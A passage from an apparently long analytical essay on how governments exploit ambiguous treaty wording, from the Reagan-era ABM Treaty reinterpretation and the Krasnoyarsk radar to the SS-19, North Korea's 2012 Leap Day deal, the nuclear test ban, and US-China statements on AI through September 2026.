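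Nitze's warning had little effect on the drafting. In the same directive, Reagan found the treaty ambiguous enough to support a new position on lasers, but found "no grounds for doubt" about the Soviet radar. Later in October, Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the restrictive interpretation in practice.

Claiming the right without using it still benefited the Pentagon. The government saw how Congress, the allies and Moscow reacted before it spent money on a disputed test, and a later request to use the right could start from a settled presidential position. Reagan himself used the directive this way in February 1987, when he reread it aloud to his advisers and concluded that his decision against restructuring SDI had been only temporary.

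### What the Soviet Union had accepted

The official case rested on the work of Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former federal judge. He argued that American negotiators had asked for a ban on developing and testing exotic systems in space, but that the Soviets had never accepted it. If he was right, the restrictive interpretation was only a unilateral American position, and the United States had been observing a limit that did not bind the Soviet Union.

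Nitze, who had been on the American delegation and had reread the negotiating record, mostly supported him. In Nitze's account, the Soviet side resisted strict controls on futuristic systems and only reluctantly agreed to limit their deployment. John Rhinelander, the delegation's legal adviser in 1972, remembered it differently, though he admitted he was relying on fifteen-year-old memories. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Nitze in early 1987 that the American negotiator Sidney Graybeal and the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov had agreed that Article V covered both current and new technologies. Nitze replied that Karpov had spoken only of future systems, which could have meant new models of the old technology.

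Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, first examined the record of what the Nixon administration had told the Senate when it asked for consent to the treaty. His findings appeared in March 1987, and the Los Angeles Times reported them in *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Nunn said the record showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that senators had understood they were approving a ban on developing and testing space-based exotic weapons. He had found no statement that explicitly supported the broad interpretation. He accused Sofaer of omitting key testimony and contradicting the record.

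In a private meeting that February, Shultz acknowledged that Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, had presented the treaty to the Senate under the restrictive interpretation. Weinberger, the current defense secretary, answered that Laird had been talking about traditional technologies. Senator Pete Wilson, a Republican who had spent six hours reading the secret negotiating record, accepted that the Senate had heard the restrictive version. He argued that American negotiators had failed to get the Soviets to agree to it and then told the Senate that they had succeeded. Nunn replied that, if that were true, there would be a "first-class royal mess", because the president would have one contract with the Soviets and a different one with the Senate.

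Nunn and Wilson were partly answering different questions. Laird's statements to the Senate are good evidence of what the American government believed it had signed, and they gave senators a strong claim against a president who wanted to reinterpret the treaty. But they can't prove that Soviet negotiators had agreed to the same reading. To show that, Nunn needed the negotiating record. He argued that Sofaer had confused two separate subjects of the talks, as a letter in the Los Angeles Times' *Interpreting the ABM Treaty* explains. For example, a Soviet refusal to ban future systems at fixed sites wouldn't show that Moscow had also rejected the ban on space-based ones.

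Later practice was a bigger problem for Sofaer, because it counts for more in interpreting a treaty than negotiating history, on which his case depended heavily. In early 1987 officials discovered that the American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance, had explained the American understanding of exotic systems there in May 1985, five months before McFarlane's broadcast. The NSC staff told Reagan that the statement could be "very damaging". Weinberger called it "loose conversation" and said that the official responsible should be retired.

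A single American statement wouldn't establish a shared understanding, and the Soviet position had also shifted. The NSC staff wrote that most people believed Moscow had resisted the restrictive interpretation until SDI appeared, after which the two governments "flip-flopped". Moscow's interpretation seems to have followed its interests about as closely as Washington's did.

Administration officials disagreed on how much to claim for the broad interpretation. By 1987 Weinberger and others were calling it the "legally correct interpretation", while the State Department preferred "fully justified", which leaves open that the other reading is also defensible. Sofaer kept to the State Department's wording in a new study in May 1987, while admitting that some Nixon officials had implied the opposite to the Senate. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* noted that both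 governments had by then adhered to the restrictive interpretation for fifteen years.

Nunn clearly had the better case about what the Senate approved. Nitze's evidence makes it less certain what the Soviets agreed to. But Sofaer needed more than uncertainty, because he was asking the government to abandon a position it had defended since 1972, including to the Soviet Union.

### Planning to miss

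In December 1986, Weinberger asked Reagan to start using the broad interpretation. He wanted to prepare for a first deployment in the mid-1990s, built around satellites carrying small interceptors that would destroy missiles by colliding with them. Under the restrictive interpretation, SDI engineers had to limit anything they tested in space so that it clearly couldn't replace an ABM component, and they couldn't test sensors and weapons together at full strength. A future president would therefore not have seen a complete prototype work before deciding whether to leave the treaty.

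Weinberger's favorite example was the Delta 181 experiment. Its predecessor, Delta 180, had intercepted an object in orbit in 1986 and shown that a sensor could pick out a rocket's metal body inside its exhaust plume. Weinberger wanted the next test to hit a missile. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, he complained on February 10, 1987, that Delta 181 had begun as an intercept and was "now redesigned to miss".

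He returned to the subject at a meeting a few weeks later. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Shultz asks him what happens "if we plan for a miss and we hit it". Reagan then wonders whether the government would say it had intended to miss, "but whoops".

The joke reflected a real weakness of the restrictive interpretation, which was that a test's legality could depend on limits that outsiders couldn't see. Weinberger's complaint about waste was also fair, because his engineers were learning less from their tests than they could have.

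He was less convincing about the urgency. In January 1987, *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner* reminded the two men's NSC superior that Reagan had ordered quarterly reports on what the restrictive interpretation was costing. The Pentagon hadn't sent one in more than a year. When the NSC staff asked which tests needed the broad interpretation and when, they got "fairly general answers". In February 1987, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 261*, Reagan gave the Pentagon until April 30 to describe the first tests that would require the broad interpretation and give their dates.

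The broad interpretation also might not have permitted the test Weinberger wanted. The Pentagon hoped to add a space-based interceptor to Delta 181 and fire it at a target launched from earth. In March 1987, Nitze examined the legal argument in another *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* and found a problem at nearly every step.

The interceptor was a missile, and interceptor missiles are on the list in Article II. If it was an ABM interceptor, Article V seemed to ban testing it from space on either interpretation. If it was some other kind of missile, Article VI banned giving it the ability to stop ballistic missiles. Pentagon lawyers tried to avoid both bans by arguing that the interceptor homed in on infrared and ultraviolet light instead of radar, so its guidance used "other physical principles" and the whole device was a hybrid covered by Agreed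 Statement D. But the United States had been working on an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972, and nobody had claimed then that the treaty didn't cover it. Nitze also couldn't see why a hybrid that no longer counted as an ABM interceptor wouldn't fall under Article VI. The lawyers then had to call the launcher a hybrid too, because it carried an advanced sensor, although the sensor was placed there only for convenience.

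Some officials went further, arguing that if one component used other physical principles, every component of the system should be exempt from the treaty's main limits. Nitze applied this argument to the Soviet Galosh interceptors around Moscow. He asked whether the Soviet Union could ignore all the limits on the Galosh system except Agreed Statement D if its engineers changed only the final guidance. "Common sense would suggest the answer must be no", he wrote.

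Even Weinberger eventually acknowledged that it was unclear whether kinetic interceptors used other physical principles. If they did not, both interpretations would prohibit testing them in space. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Weinberger to the President's Assistant*, a later request for a legal opinion, called this the "one central issue" that remained. *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State (Sofaer)* told Shultz that in December 1987 the NSC staff had ordered Sofaer to answer the question by mid-January. So more than two years after McFarlane claimed the right, the government still didn't know whether that right covered the weapon it most wanted to test.

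### "What is a component"

Rhinelander and Nitze disagreed about what had been agreed in 1972, but they both thought the choice between the two interpretations was not the central issue. Rhinelander said the central issue was "what is a component". Under either interpretation, the treaty did not restrict many devices. An infrared telescope on an aircraft could help find a warhead, and at some level of performance it would substitute for a radar and so count as a component. Nobody had agreed on that level, so "component" was vague in the same way as "large" in the case of Northland's radar.

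The treaty already used a numerical threshold to separate the large radars it limited from smaller ones. The threshold was three million watt-square meters, calculated by multiplying a radar's power by the area of its antenna. Nitze had discussed extending this method to new technologies, including lasers, particle beams and kinetic energy weapons, with the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov. Under this approach, the parties would set a threshold for each technology, allow testing below it and agree on rules for testing above it.

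The State Department turned this into a proposal that officials called Option C. It would set thresholds for lasers and other directed-energy weapons based on power in watts and the diameter of the optics, and for kinetic interceptors based on velocity. A device above its threshold would count as a component. Sensors other than radars would face no limits unless they were tested together with a weapon. The United States would stay in the treaty through 1996 and could deploy defenses after that unless the parties agreed otherwise.

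Supporters thought Option C would let engineers plan without a legal dispute over each experiment, and might head off stricter limits from Congress. It would also have made the quarrel over Agreed Statement D largely irrelevant, because the parties would no longer need to agree on what it had meant in 1972. In March Nitze traced the original problem to the negotiators' attempt to guard the treaty against technologies they didn't yet understand and couldn't define, but by 1987 people knew much more about lasers.

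Weinberger opposed defining the limits on SDI research. He told the February meeting that the United States didn't need to get into "haggling with the Soviets over how many watts" a laser could have. A few months earlier, in a text filed with Ikle's *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)*, he had warned that defining what the research could not do would injure the program, "probably fatally". This was sensible from his point of view, because leaving a word undefined let the Pentagon make the first judgment about its own devices.

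More troublingly, the interagency group that analyzed Option C expected to have very low confidence in even detecting tests of many such devices in space, let alone measuring them. American intelligence could have measured a device's power to within a factor of two at best. If the limit were one million watts, a Soviet laser measured at one million could actually be well below or well above it. The officials had already found that degree of uncertainty inadequate for limits on nuclear tests. An exact limit removes disputes over wording, but it does little to deter violations if neither side can tell whether the other has exceeded it.

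The group also worried that critics in Congress could treat an offer of thresholds as an admission that the broad interpretation was wrong, and then hold SDI to the proposed numbers even if Moscow never accepted them.

Shultz supported the idea but refused to discuss it at the February meeting because he was sure it would leak. A week later Reagan told his negotiators not to give Moscow the impression that the United States would accept further restrictions "through the process of clarifying the terms" of a fifteen-year-old treaty. They could ask about Soviet definitions but not accept them. American and Russian negotiators returned to using speeds as boundaries in the 1997 demarcation agreements, after SDI had ended.

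### Why the claim stayed on paper

Reagan was inclined to go ahead. "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" he asked at the meeting on February 3, 1987. Frank Carlucci, by then the national security adviser, answered that Congress could cut the program's funding if it were surprised. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, agreed.

They had reason to worry about Congress. Shultz reminded the meeting that the current appropriation already limited SDI to the restrictive interpretation. Nunn had warned Reagan by letter that an abrupt change would provoke "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions". Senators from both parties who visited the arms talks in Geneva told the American delegation that they had the votes to cut SDI funding and to block spending on tests beyond the restrictive interpretation. Weinberger insisted that only the president interprets treaties,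 but he needed Congress to pay for the satellites. By March Reagan was willing to promise restraint until January 1988 in return for support.

Nunn's committee wrote limits on testing into the next defense bill, and the administration threatened a veto. The resulting law, enacted in December 1987, limited that year's SDI money to development and testing the administration had already planned, which fit the restrictive interpretation, but it didn't decide what the treaty meant. Congress passed similar limits in the following years. When the Senate consented to the INF Treaty in 1988, it attached a condition about how presidents may interpret treaties.

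Allied governments added to the pressure. The NSC staff expected Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, and Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, to face strong criticism at home if Reagan changed policy, and feared that some allies would leave SDI projects. They also expected Moscow to slow the arms talks or use the change as an excuse to speed up work on its own defenses.

The broad interpretation would have given Soviet engineers the same freedom to test as American ones. Its supporters thought this would still favor the United States, because American plans depended on space, whereas the Soviet Union preferred fixed, land-based defenses, which it could already test fully. But Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, told Reagan that the Soviet program was roughly comparable to the American one, although he expected no Soviet space-based systems until well into the 1990s. Weinberger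 pointed to Soviet lasers and heavy rockets and said that "with no restrictions, they can go as fast as they wish". He probably meant this as a reason to hurry, but it was also an argument for keeping restrictions. Shultz reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously believed the United States would not benefit if the Soviet Union left the treaty.

Broader versions of the American argument were more useful to the Soviet Union, which already had working missile defenses. If one new component exempted a whole system from the treaty, Moscow could have exempted its existing Galosh interceptors by changing their guidance, while the United States would have gained permission for an experiment.

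The declassified papers from 1985 to 1987 contain no SDI test that relied on the broad interpretation. The engineers designed both Delta 180 and Delta 181 to comply with the restrictive one, and Delta 181 flew in February 1988 as a sensor experiment. The United States claimed that tests under the broad interpretation would be lawful, but it had not run one that would have given it what the Soviet Union had bargained to prevent. The case is strong evidence that a government can find a plausible reading when it wants one. It is much weaker evidence about whether a government can act on such a reading and keep the other side in the agreement, because the Soviet Union never had to decide how to respond to such a test.

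It is also hard to say which restraint mattered most. Congress had the most direct control because it could refuse to fund tests. But the restrictive interpretation still allowed most of the work SDI was ready to do, so the government gave up less by waiting than Weinberger suggested. If a finished weapon had existed in 1987, the same objections might not have been enough.

The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* notes that the permissive interpretation remained official policy under Reagan and George H.W. Bush. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it considered the restrictive interpretation correct and would follow it.

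## Other ways treaty wording has been used

The Reagan administration claimed a right to test weapons in space but never used it. The Soviet Union and North Korea went further by building or launching the disputed systems while insisting that they complied. They relied on other kinds of wording: an exception for a stated purpose, a term that only one side had defined, and a choice of name. The current quarrel between the United States and China over nuclear testing stems from a core term that nobody defined.

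### A radar for tracking satellites

A country that wants to shoot down missiles over its whole territory needs large radars to track the warheads and direct the interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so the ABM Treaty's negotiators reasoned that banning them inland would let each side spot a forbidden defense long before it worked. But both countries also wanted early-warning radars, which detect an attack and can look much like the radars used for missile defense.

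Article VI(b) of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* restricts early-warning radars by position. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text, each party promises not to deploy new ones "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". Agreed Statement F adds a limit on power, banning phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, above the three-million threshold. One exception depends on the radar's purpose and covers radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space".

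In 1979 the Soviet government approved a new series of early-warning radars, including one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It would have closed a gap in coverage to the northeast, where American submarines carried missiles in the Pacific. A legal site on the periphery, such as Noril'sk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure. Two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later wrote that the defense minister and the General Staff chose the inland site mainly because it was cheaper. Michael Krepon, who retells their account in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), calls the space-tracking explanation a cover story that was "not entirely false". Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, agrees that the radar would certainly have tracked objects in space, but says it should have counted as an early-warning radar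 because it was the same type as those at Pechora and Gabala.

American officials began complaining about the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and the Soviet government replied that it was for tracking objects in space. A press report, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, describes a flat bank of antennas 22 stories tall. The antennas faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that this orientation was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early warning but not very useful for tracking satellites.

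The American government also said less in public than it knew. It was right that the radar broke the rule, but it described the radar's purpose in more alarming terms than its own analysts did. It argued that the radar could help run a nationwide missile defense. But Gordon, in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reports that Gates had told Congress the installation was "potentially quite vulnerable" and that some analysts therefore doubted its value for that purpose. In June 1986 the CIA correctly concluded in an internal report that the radar was meant to close the early-warning gap, and that Soviet planners had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. Hoffman (2010) notes in *The Glasnost tours* that the agency didn't declassify the report until 2000.

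By 1986, at least some Soviet officials didn't believe the public justification for the radar. On December 24 of that year, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defense for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a reference note for his superiors that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faces into the country (National Security Archive translation). He also wrote that Soviet officials had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about space.

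The Soviet government still sought concessions in return for giving up the radar. In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev offered a one-year halt in construction, and Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantling. A month later five senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, recommended holding out for American concessions. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, which would have restrained SDI. Karpov told reporters at the time that the radar was legal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

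Karpov was more candid in private. Over lunch on the first day of the treaty's five-yearly review, held in Geneva that August, he told the American delegation's leader, William Burns, that the Soviets recognized that the radar was in the wrong location. He suggested limiting its beam so that it could only track objects in space, and later proposed that both countries run it together. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Burns turned down everything short of destroying the radar. The review ended without a joint statement. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States called the radar a "clear violation", threatened to declare a material breach, and ruled out any new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. The next day, the *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) "once again confirmed" that the radar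 was for tracking space objects.

The claim lasted another year. In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the radar would come down. In October he told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort out the facts. Hoffman doubts this, because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed the recommendation to hold out for concessions.

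The exception for space tracking didn't permit an early-warning radar inland. It had no test of purpose, but it only lifted the power limit in Agreed Statement F, so Moscow had to maintain that this wasn't an early-warning radar. Anyone with a satellite photograph could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, and by 1987 a Swedish company was selling such photographs. Nitze had warned that the broad interpretation would undercut the American case, but prominent American supporters of arms control, including Gerard Smith, publicly rejected the Soviet explanation. In the model from the Northland example, d and c were both close to 1, and L was large because Gorbachev wanted the strategic arms treaty that the radar was blocking.

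### Radars in Greenland and England

The Soviet government, in turn, accused the United States of violating the treaty by replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased-array ones. Article VI(b) allows new early-warning radars only on the edge of a party's own "national territory", and neither site is on US territory.

Shultz and Shevardnadze argued about this in September 1988. According to the State Department record, Shultz said that the treaty had "grandfathered" Thule and Fylingdales because radars already stood there in 1972, and that modernization was permitted. Karpov replied that none of the five radars there in 1972 had been phased-array, and that the new ones far exceeded the threshold of three million. He said the Americans could legally have built them in Connecticut or Washington, but not at those two sites. Shevardnadze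 had let members of Congress see Krasnoyarsk, and he asked for a similar visit. Shultz told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say" and declined the request.

The Americans had some support in the text, since Article VI(b) covers only radars deployed "in the future". But Article VII, which expressly allows modernization, covers ABM systems and their components, and an early-warning radar is not supposed to be either. The Americans therefore had to infer a right to modernize, and then stretch it to cover replacing one kind of radar with a much more capable kind. Their best argument was that radars so far from American borders would be of little use in defending American territory, whereas the treaty's drafters had worried about radars like Krasnoyarsk. The Soviets replied that the new radars, together with others on American soil, could still provide a base for a national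 defense.

The Soviet complaint was stronger on the treaty's wording alone than its reception suggests. Moscow eventually agreed to dismantle Krasnoyarsk without a matching American concession, and Shevardnadze was still complaining about the two American sites when he announced the decision. The United States kept its disputed radars, partly because its reading of the treaty was more plausible and partly because Moscow needed the wider agreement more than Washington did.

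### "Heavy" missiles

The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of each side's launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). A freeze on launchers does little if a government can put much bigger missiles in them, so Article II banned converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for modern "heavy" ones (text reproduced in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*). The American government was especially worried about the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile. According to a summary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the ban was meant to stop the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with weapons like the SS-9.

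American negotiators asked for a definition of a "heavy" ICBM, and the Soviet delegation refused. The documents accompanying the agreement, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, list the American definition as a unilateral statement rather than an agreed statement or common understanding. Under that definition, the United States would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the Soviet SS-11, the largest light ICBM then in service on either side.

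In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began putting a new missile, the SS-19, into converted SS-11 silos. It was smaller than the SS-9 but much larger than the SS-11, and it could carry up to six independently targeted warheads. It was a heavy missile by the American definition. The Soviet government replied, correctly, that it had never accepted that definition.

Under the Vienna rules, the American definition of a heavy missile carried even less weight than the note Southland handed over at the signing ceremony, because the Soviet delegation had considered a definition and turned it down. It would have been difficult to call the SS-19 a breach, but whether it was a defection is a closer question. The Americans had accepted a larger Soviet launcher force and thought the limit on heavy missiles was part of what they got in return. But they signed knowing that the Soviets rejected their definition,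 so they could hardly claim to have been misled.

The agreement's second safeguard was a limit on enlarging silos. The parties agreed that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, but this left open whether both width and depth could grow. A silo that is 15 percent wider holds about 32 percent more, since 1.15 squared is 1.32. If it is also 15 percent deeper, it holds about 52 percent more. Soviet designers could also use the space inside a silo more fully, so the limit on silo size only indirectly limited missile size.

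The Ford administration raised the SS-19 with Moscow and looked for a better rule in the next treaty. In November 1975, the American list of unresolved issues still included the definition of a heavy ICBM (*SALT Two Joint Draft Text*, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library). The parties agreed on a definition in SALT II, which they signed in 1979. A missile counted as heavy if its launch weight or payload capacity exceeded that of the SS-19, the heaviest light missile either side had deployed by then. They also replaced the rule on silo dimensions with a 32 percent cap on increases in silo volume (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, American Presidency Project).

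The Americans got their definition in SALT II, but only after the Soviet Union had deployed the missile they had wanted to prevent, and the definition classed that missile as light. The United States never ratified SALT II, though both governments largely observed it for several years. This is the clearest example among these cases of a state keeping both the agreement and the gain. The Soviet Union could do so without an ingenious reading of the text because the United States had been willing to sign without a definition.

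### A missile under another name

A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit uses much the same technology as a long-range missile. A government that has promised not to launch missiles can therefore learn a good deal about them by launching satellites, if its partner accepts that satellite launches do not break the promise.

On February 29, 2012, after talks in Beijing, the United States and North Korea announced the Leap Day deal in separate statements instead of a shared text. The statements broadly matched but had "some differences in nuances and details", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *N.Korea Agrees to Nuclear, Missile and Uranium Enrichment Activity Moratoria* (2012). In the American version, North Korea agreed to a moratorium on long-range missile launches, nuclear tests and nuclear activities at its Yongbyon complex. It also agreed to let international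 inspectors return, and was to receive 240,000 tons of American food aid.

Within three weeks North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite in April. It gave its legal justification before the launch, saying that satellite launches were different from missile launches and that it had made this clear in all three rounds of talks. According to the Arms Control Association, State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland replied that American negotiators had "made clear unequivocally that any satellite launch would be a deal-breaker".

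Both accounts can be true. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2012) observed that telling North Korea something was not the same as getting it to agree. The American warning was a one-sided statement, like the American definition of a heavy missile in 1972. The post also noted that North Korea's statement of February 29 left out wording from 1999 that had probably treated space launches and missile launches as equivalent, an omission that should have been a warning sign. The Hudson Institute called North Korea's argument "substantively silly" because the two kinds of launch used the same technologies, but noted that Pyongyang had long read the phrase this way, so the Americans had reason to expect trouble.

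The UN Security Council had already used better wording in 2009, when it demanded that North Korea conduct no launch using ballistic missile technology. That covers a rocket whether it carries a warhead or a satellite, so the satellite launch would violate the demand even if the Leap Day deal allowed it. This is a guess, but American negotiators may have left out similar wording because North Korea would have refused to sign.

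The United States suspended the food aid in March, before the launch. The Diplomat (2012) reported congressional testimony in which a Pentagon official repeated that a satellite launch would be a deal-breaker. American officials had worked to "delink" humanitarian aid, yet they withheld the food when the deal broke down. Each government described its side of the bargain in the way that suited it. North Korea went ahead with the launch in April, which ended the deal, and the rocket broke up soon after liftoff.

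North Korea had a textual argument about as good as the Soviet one for the SS-19, but it got much less out of it because the United States responded differently. In the 1970s, the United States put up with the missile because it wanted to preserve a large agreement and negotiate another. In 2012, it was dealing with a few political commitments that were only weeks old, and it had publicly said what it would do. It stopped the food aid without having to prove a breach to anyone.

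### What counts as a nuclear explosion

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty doesn't define an explosion. During the negotiations, several nuclear powers wanted to keep the right to conduct very small tests, and proposed limits from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to hundreds of tons. In 1995 the United States backed a limit of zero, and the others publicly followed.

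Under this "zero yield" reading, the treaty bans any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. It allows subcritical experiments, in which scientists use ordinary explosives on a little plutonium without starting such a reaction. The best textual argument for zero yield is the word "any", and the negotiating history also supports that reading. A government that wanted to test more freely could argue that a reaction releasing as much energy as a few grams of TNT is not an explosion in the ordinary meaning of the word. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, thinks China and Russia may read the treaty as allowing small chain reactions, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

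The treaty's legal status adds to the uncertainty. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it, and it is not in force. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it doesn't intend to join. Neither government has conducted an acknowledged nuclear test since the 1990s. A very small test today might violate a limited legal duty, a political commitment, or neither, depending on who interprets them.

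In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a few days later he accused Russia and China of testing secretly. China denied it. "On an equal basis" could have meant nuclear explosions or something much smaller. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

The United States made its charge more specific on February 6, 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He accused China of "decoupling", which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused the United States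 of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, released some of the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 seismic event from the direction of Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles away. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratios of the seismic waves were consistent with an explosion, but that he could neither confirm nor rule out a test because the signal was weak and came from one station (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). The international test-ban organization said its station had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart and that these data alone could not establish the cause.

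The public evidence is therefore too thin to support the American accusation with confidence, but it doesn't clear China either, since a well-hidden test would leave little evidence. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments have been discussing China's nuclear arsenal in private amid American doubts about China's compliance. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off a conventional explosion underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

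*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled test of the kind China allegedly conducts.

Only the first of the five steps is certain here: the treaty doesn't define "explosion." China says it hasn't tested at all, and it hasn't argued that the treaty allows small tests. If it did set off a blast of hundreds of tons, that would be secret cheating rather than use of an unclear term, because no reasonable reading of "explosion" would exclude a blast that large.

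The wording matters more for much smaller reactions. Better seismic detection could help expose a test equivalent to hundreds of tons of explosive, but it would do little to expose one equivalent to a few pounds. From outside, a tunnel where scientists run subcritical experiments looks much like one where they produce a very small self-sustaining chain reaction. China has been expanding its test site at Lop Nur, and the United States conducts subcritical experiments in tunnels where it once tested nuclear weapons. Either government could go slightly beyond subcritical experiments, and either could justify its own tests by accusing the other of having done so.

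### How each case ended

| Form | Disputed words | What was gained | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for a stated purpose (Krasnoyarsk) | "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" | Several years of construction, but no working radar | The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar |
| Inferred right to modernize (Thule and Fylingdales) | "in the future"; "national territory" | More capable American radars at two foreign sites | Moscow protested but won no matching concession |
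| Term defined by one side (SS-19) | "heavy" | A much larger missile in converted silos | SALT II classed the missile as light |
| Category under another name (Leap Day deal) | "long-range missile launches" | One failed launch | The United States suspended food aid and the deal collapsed |
| Undefined core term (test ban) | "nuclear explosion" | Unknown, since China denies testing | Unresolved as of October 2026 |

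## What the United States and China have said together about AI

Washington and Beijing have no signed text on AI to argue about, as they do with the nuclear test ban. Their record on AI consists of readouts (a government's own written summaries of meetings), fact sheets, answers to reporters and television interviews, each from only one government.

Without a shared text, governments can evade an agreement in ways that a treaty doesn't allow. Two governments that sign the same text can still dispute what it means. If each publishes its own account, they can also dispute which words they agreed on, as the United States and North Korea did after the Leap Day deal. If an official describes an agreement on television and nobody writes it down, the other government can deny agreeing to anything.

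### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. In separate readouts, their governments said they would hold official talks on AI, which the American side tied to the risks of advanced systems. Neither leader promised to build or refrain from building anything. Nobody defined "advanced", but this hardly mattered because the word only described what the talks would cover.

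The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, and again each side published its own account. American officials had complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while Chinese officials had complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. So the two sides already differed on what a dialogue about AI was for.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Both governments included this in their own readouts, and it is still the only limit on a particular use of AI that both have put in writing. The governments didn't define control or settle at what point a decision to use nuclear weapons begins.

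The promise was probably easy to make. There is no public sign that either government wanted to let a computer launch its missiles, so Lima looks like what Downs and colleagues call a shallow agreement. Little cooperation on AI followed over the next year and a half.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two heads of state had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

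The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already described the result to CNBC in different terms. TAG24 quotes him as announcing a "protocol" on the path forward, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". In diplomacy, a protocol can be a binding treaty or just a procedure that officials follow, and Bessent gave few details.

The two men also described different purposes. Guo hoped that AI would contribute to the progress of human civilization and the common welfare, while Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. A company in either country that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download would be working against Bessent's purpose, but its government could answer that Guo's stated purpose does not rule this out.

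### Washington, September 2026

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent used the preparatory meetings to press for a way to communicate about AI incidents, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the summit.

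Xi and Trump met at the White House on September 24. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views "on risks and benefits related to SI". The next exchange was due "by November 2026". According to the fact sheet, the two countries also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

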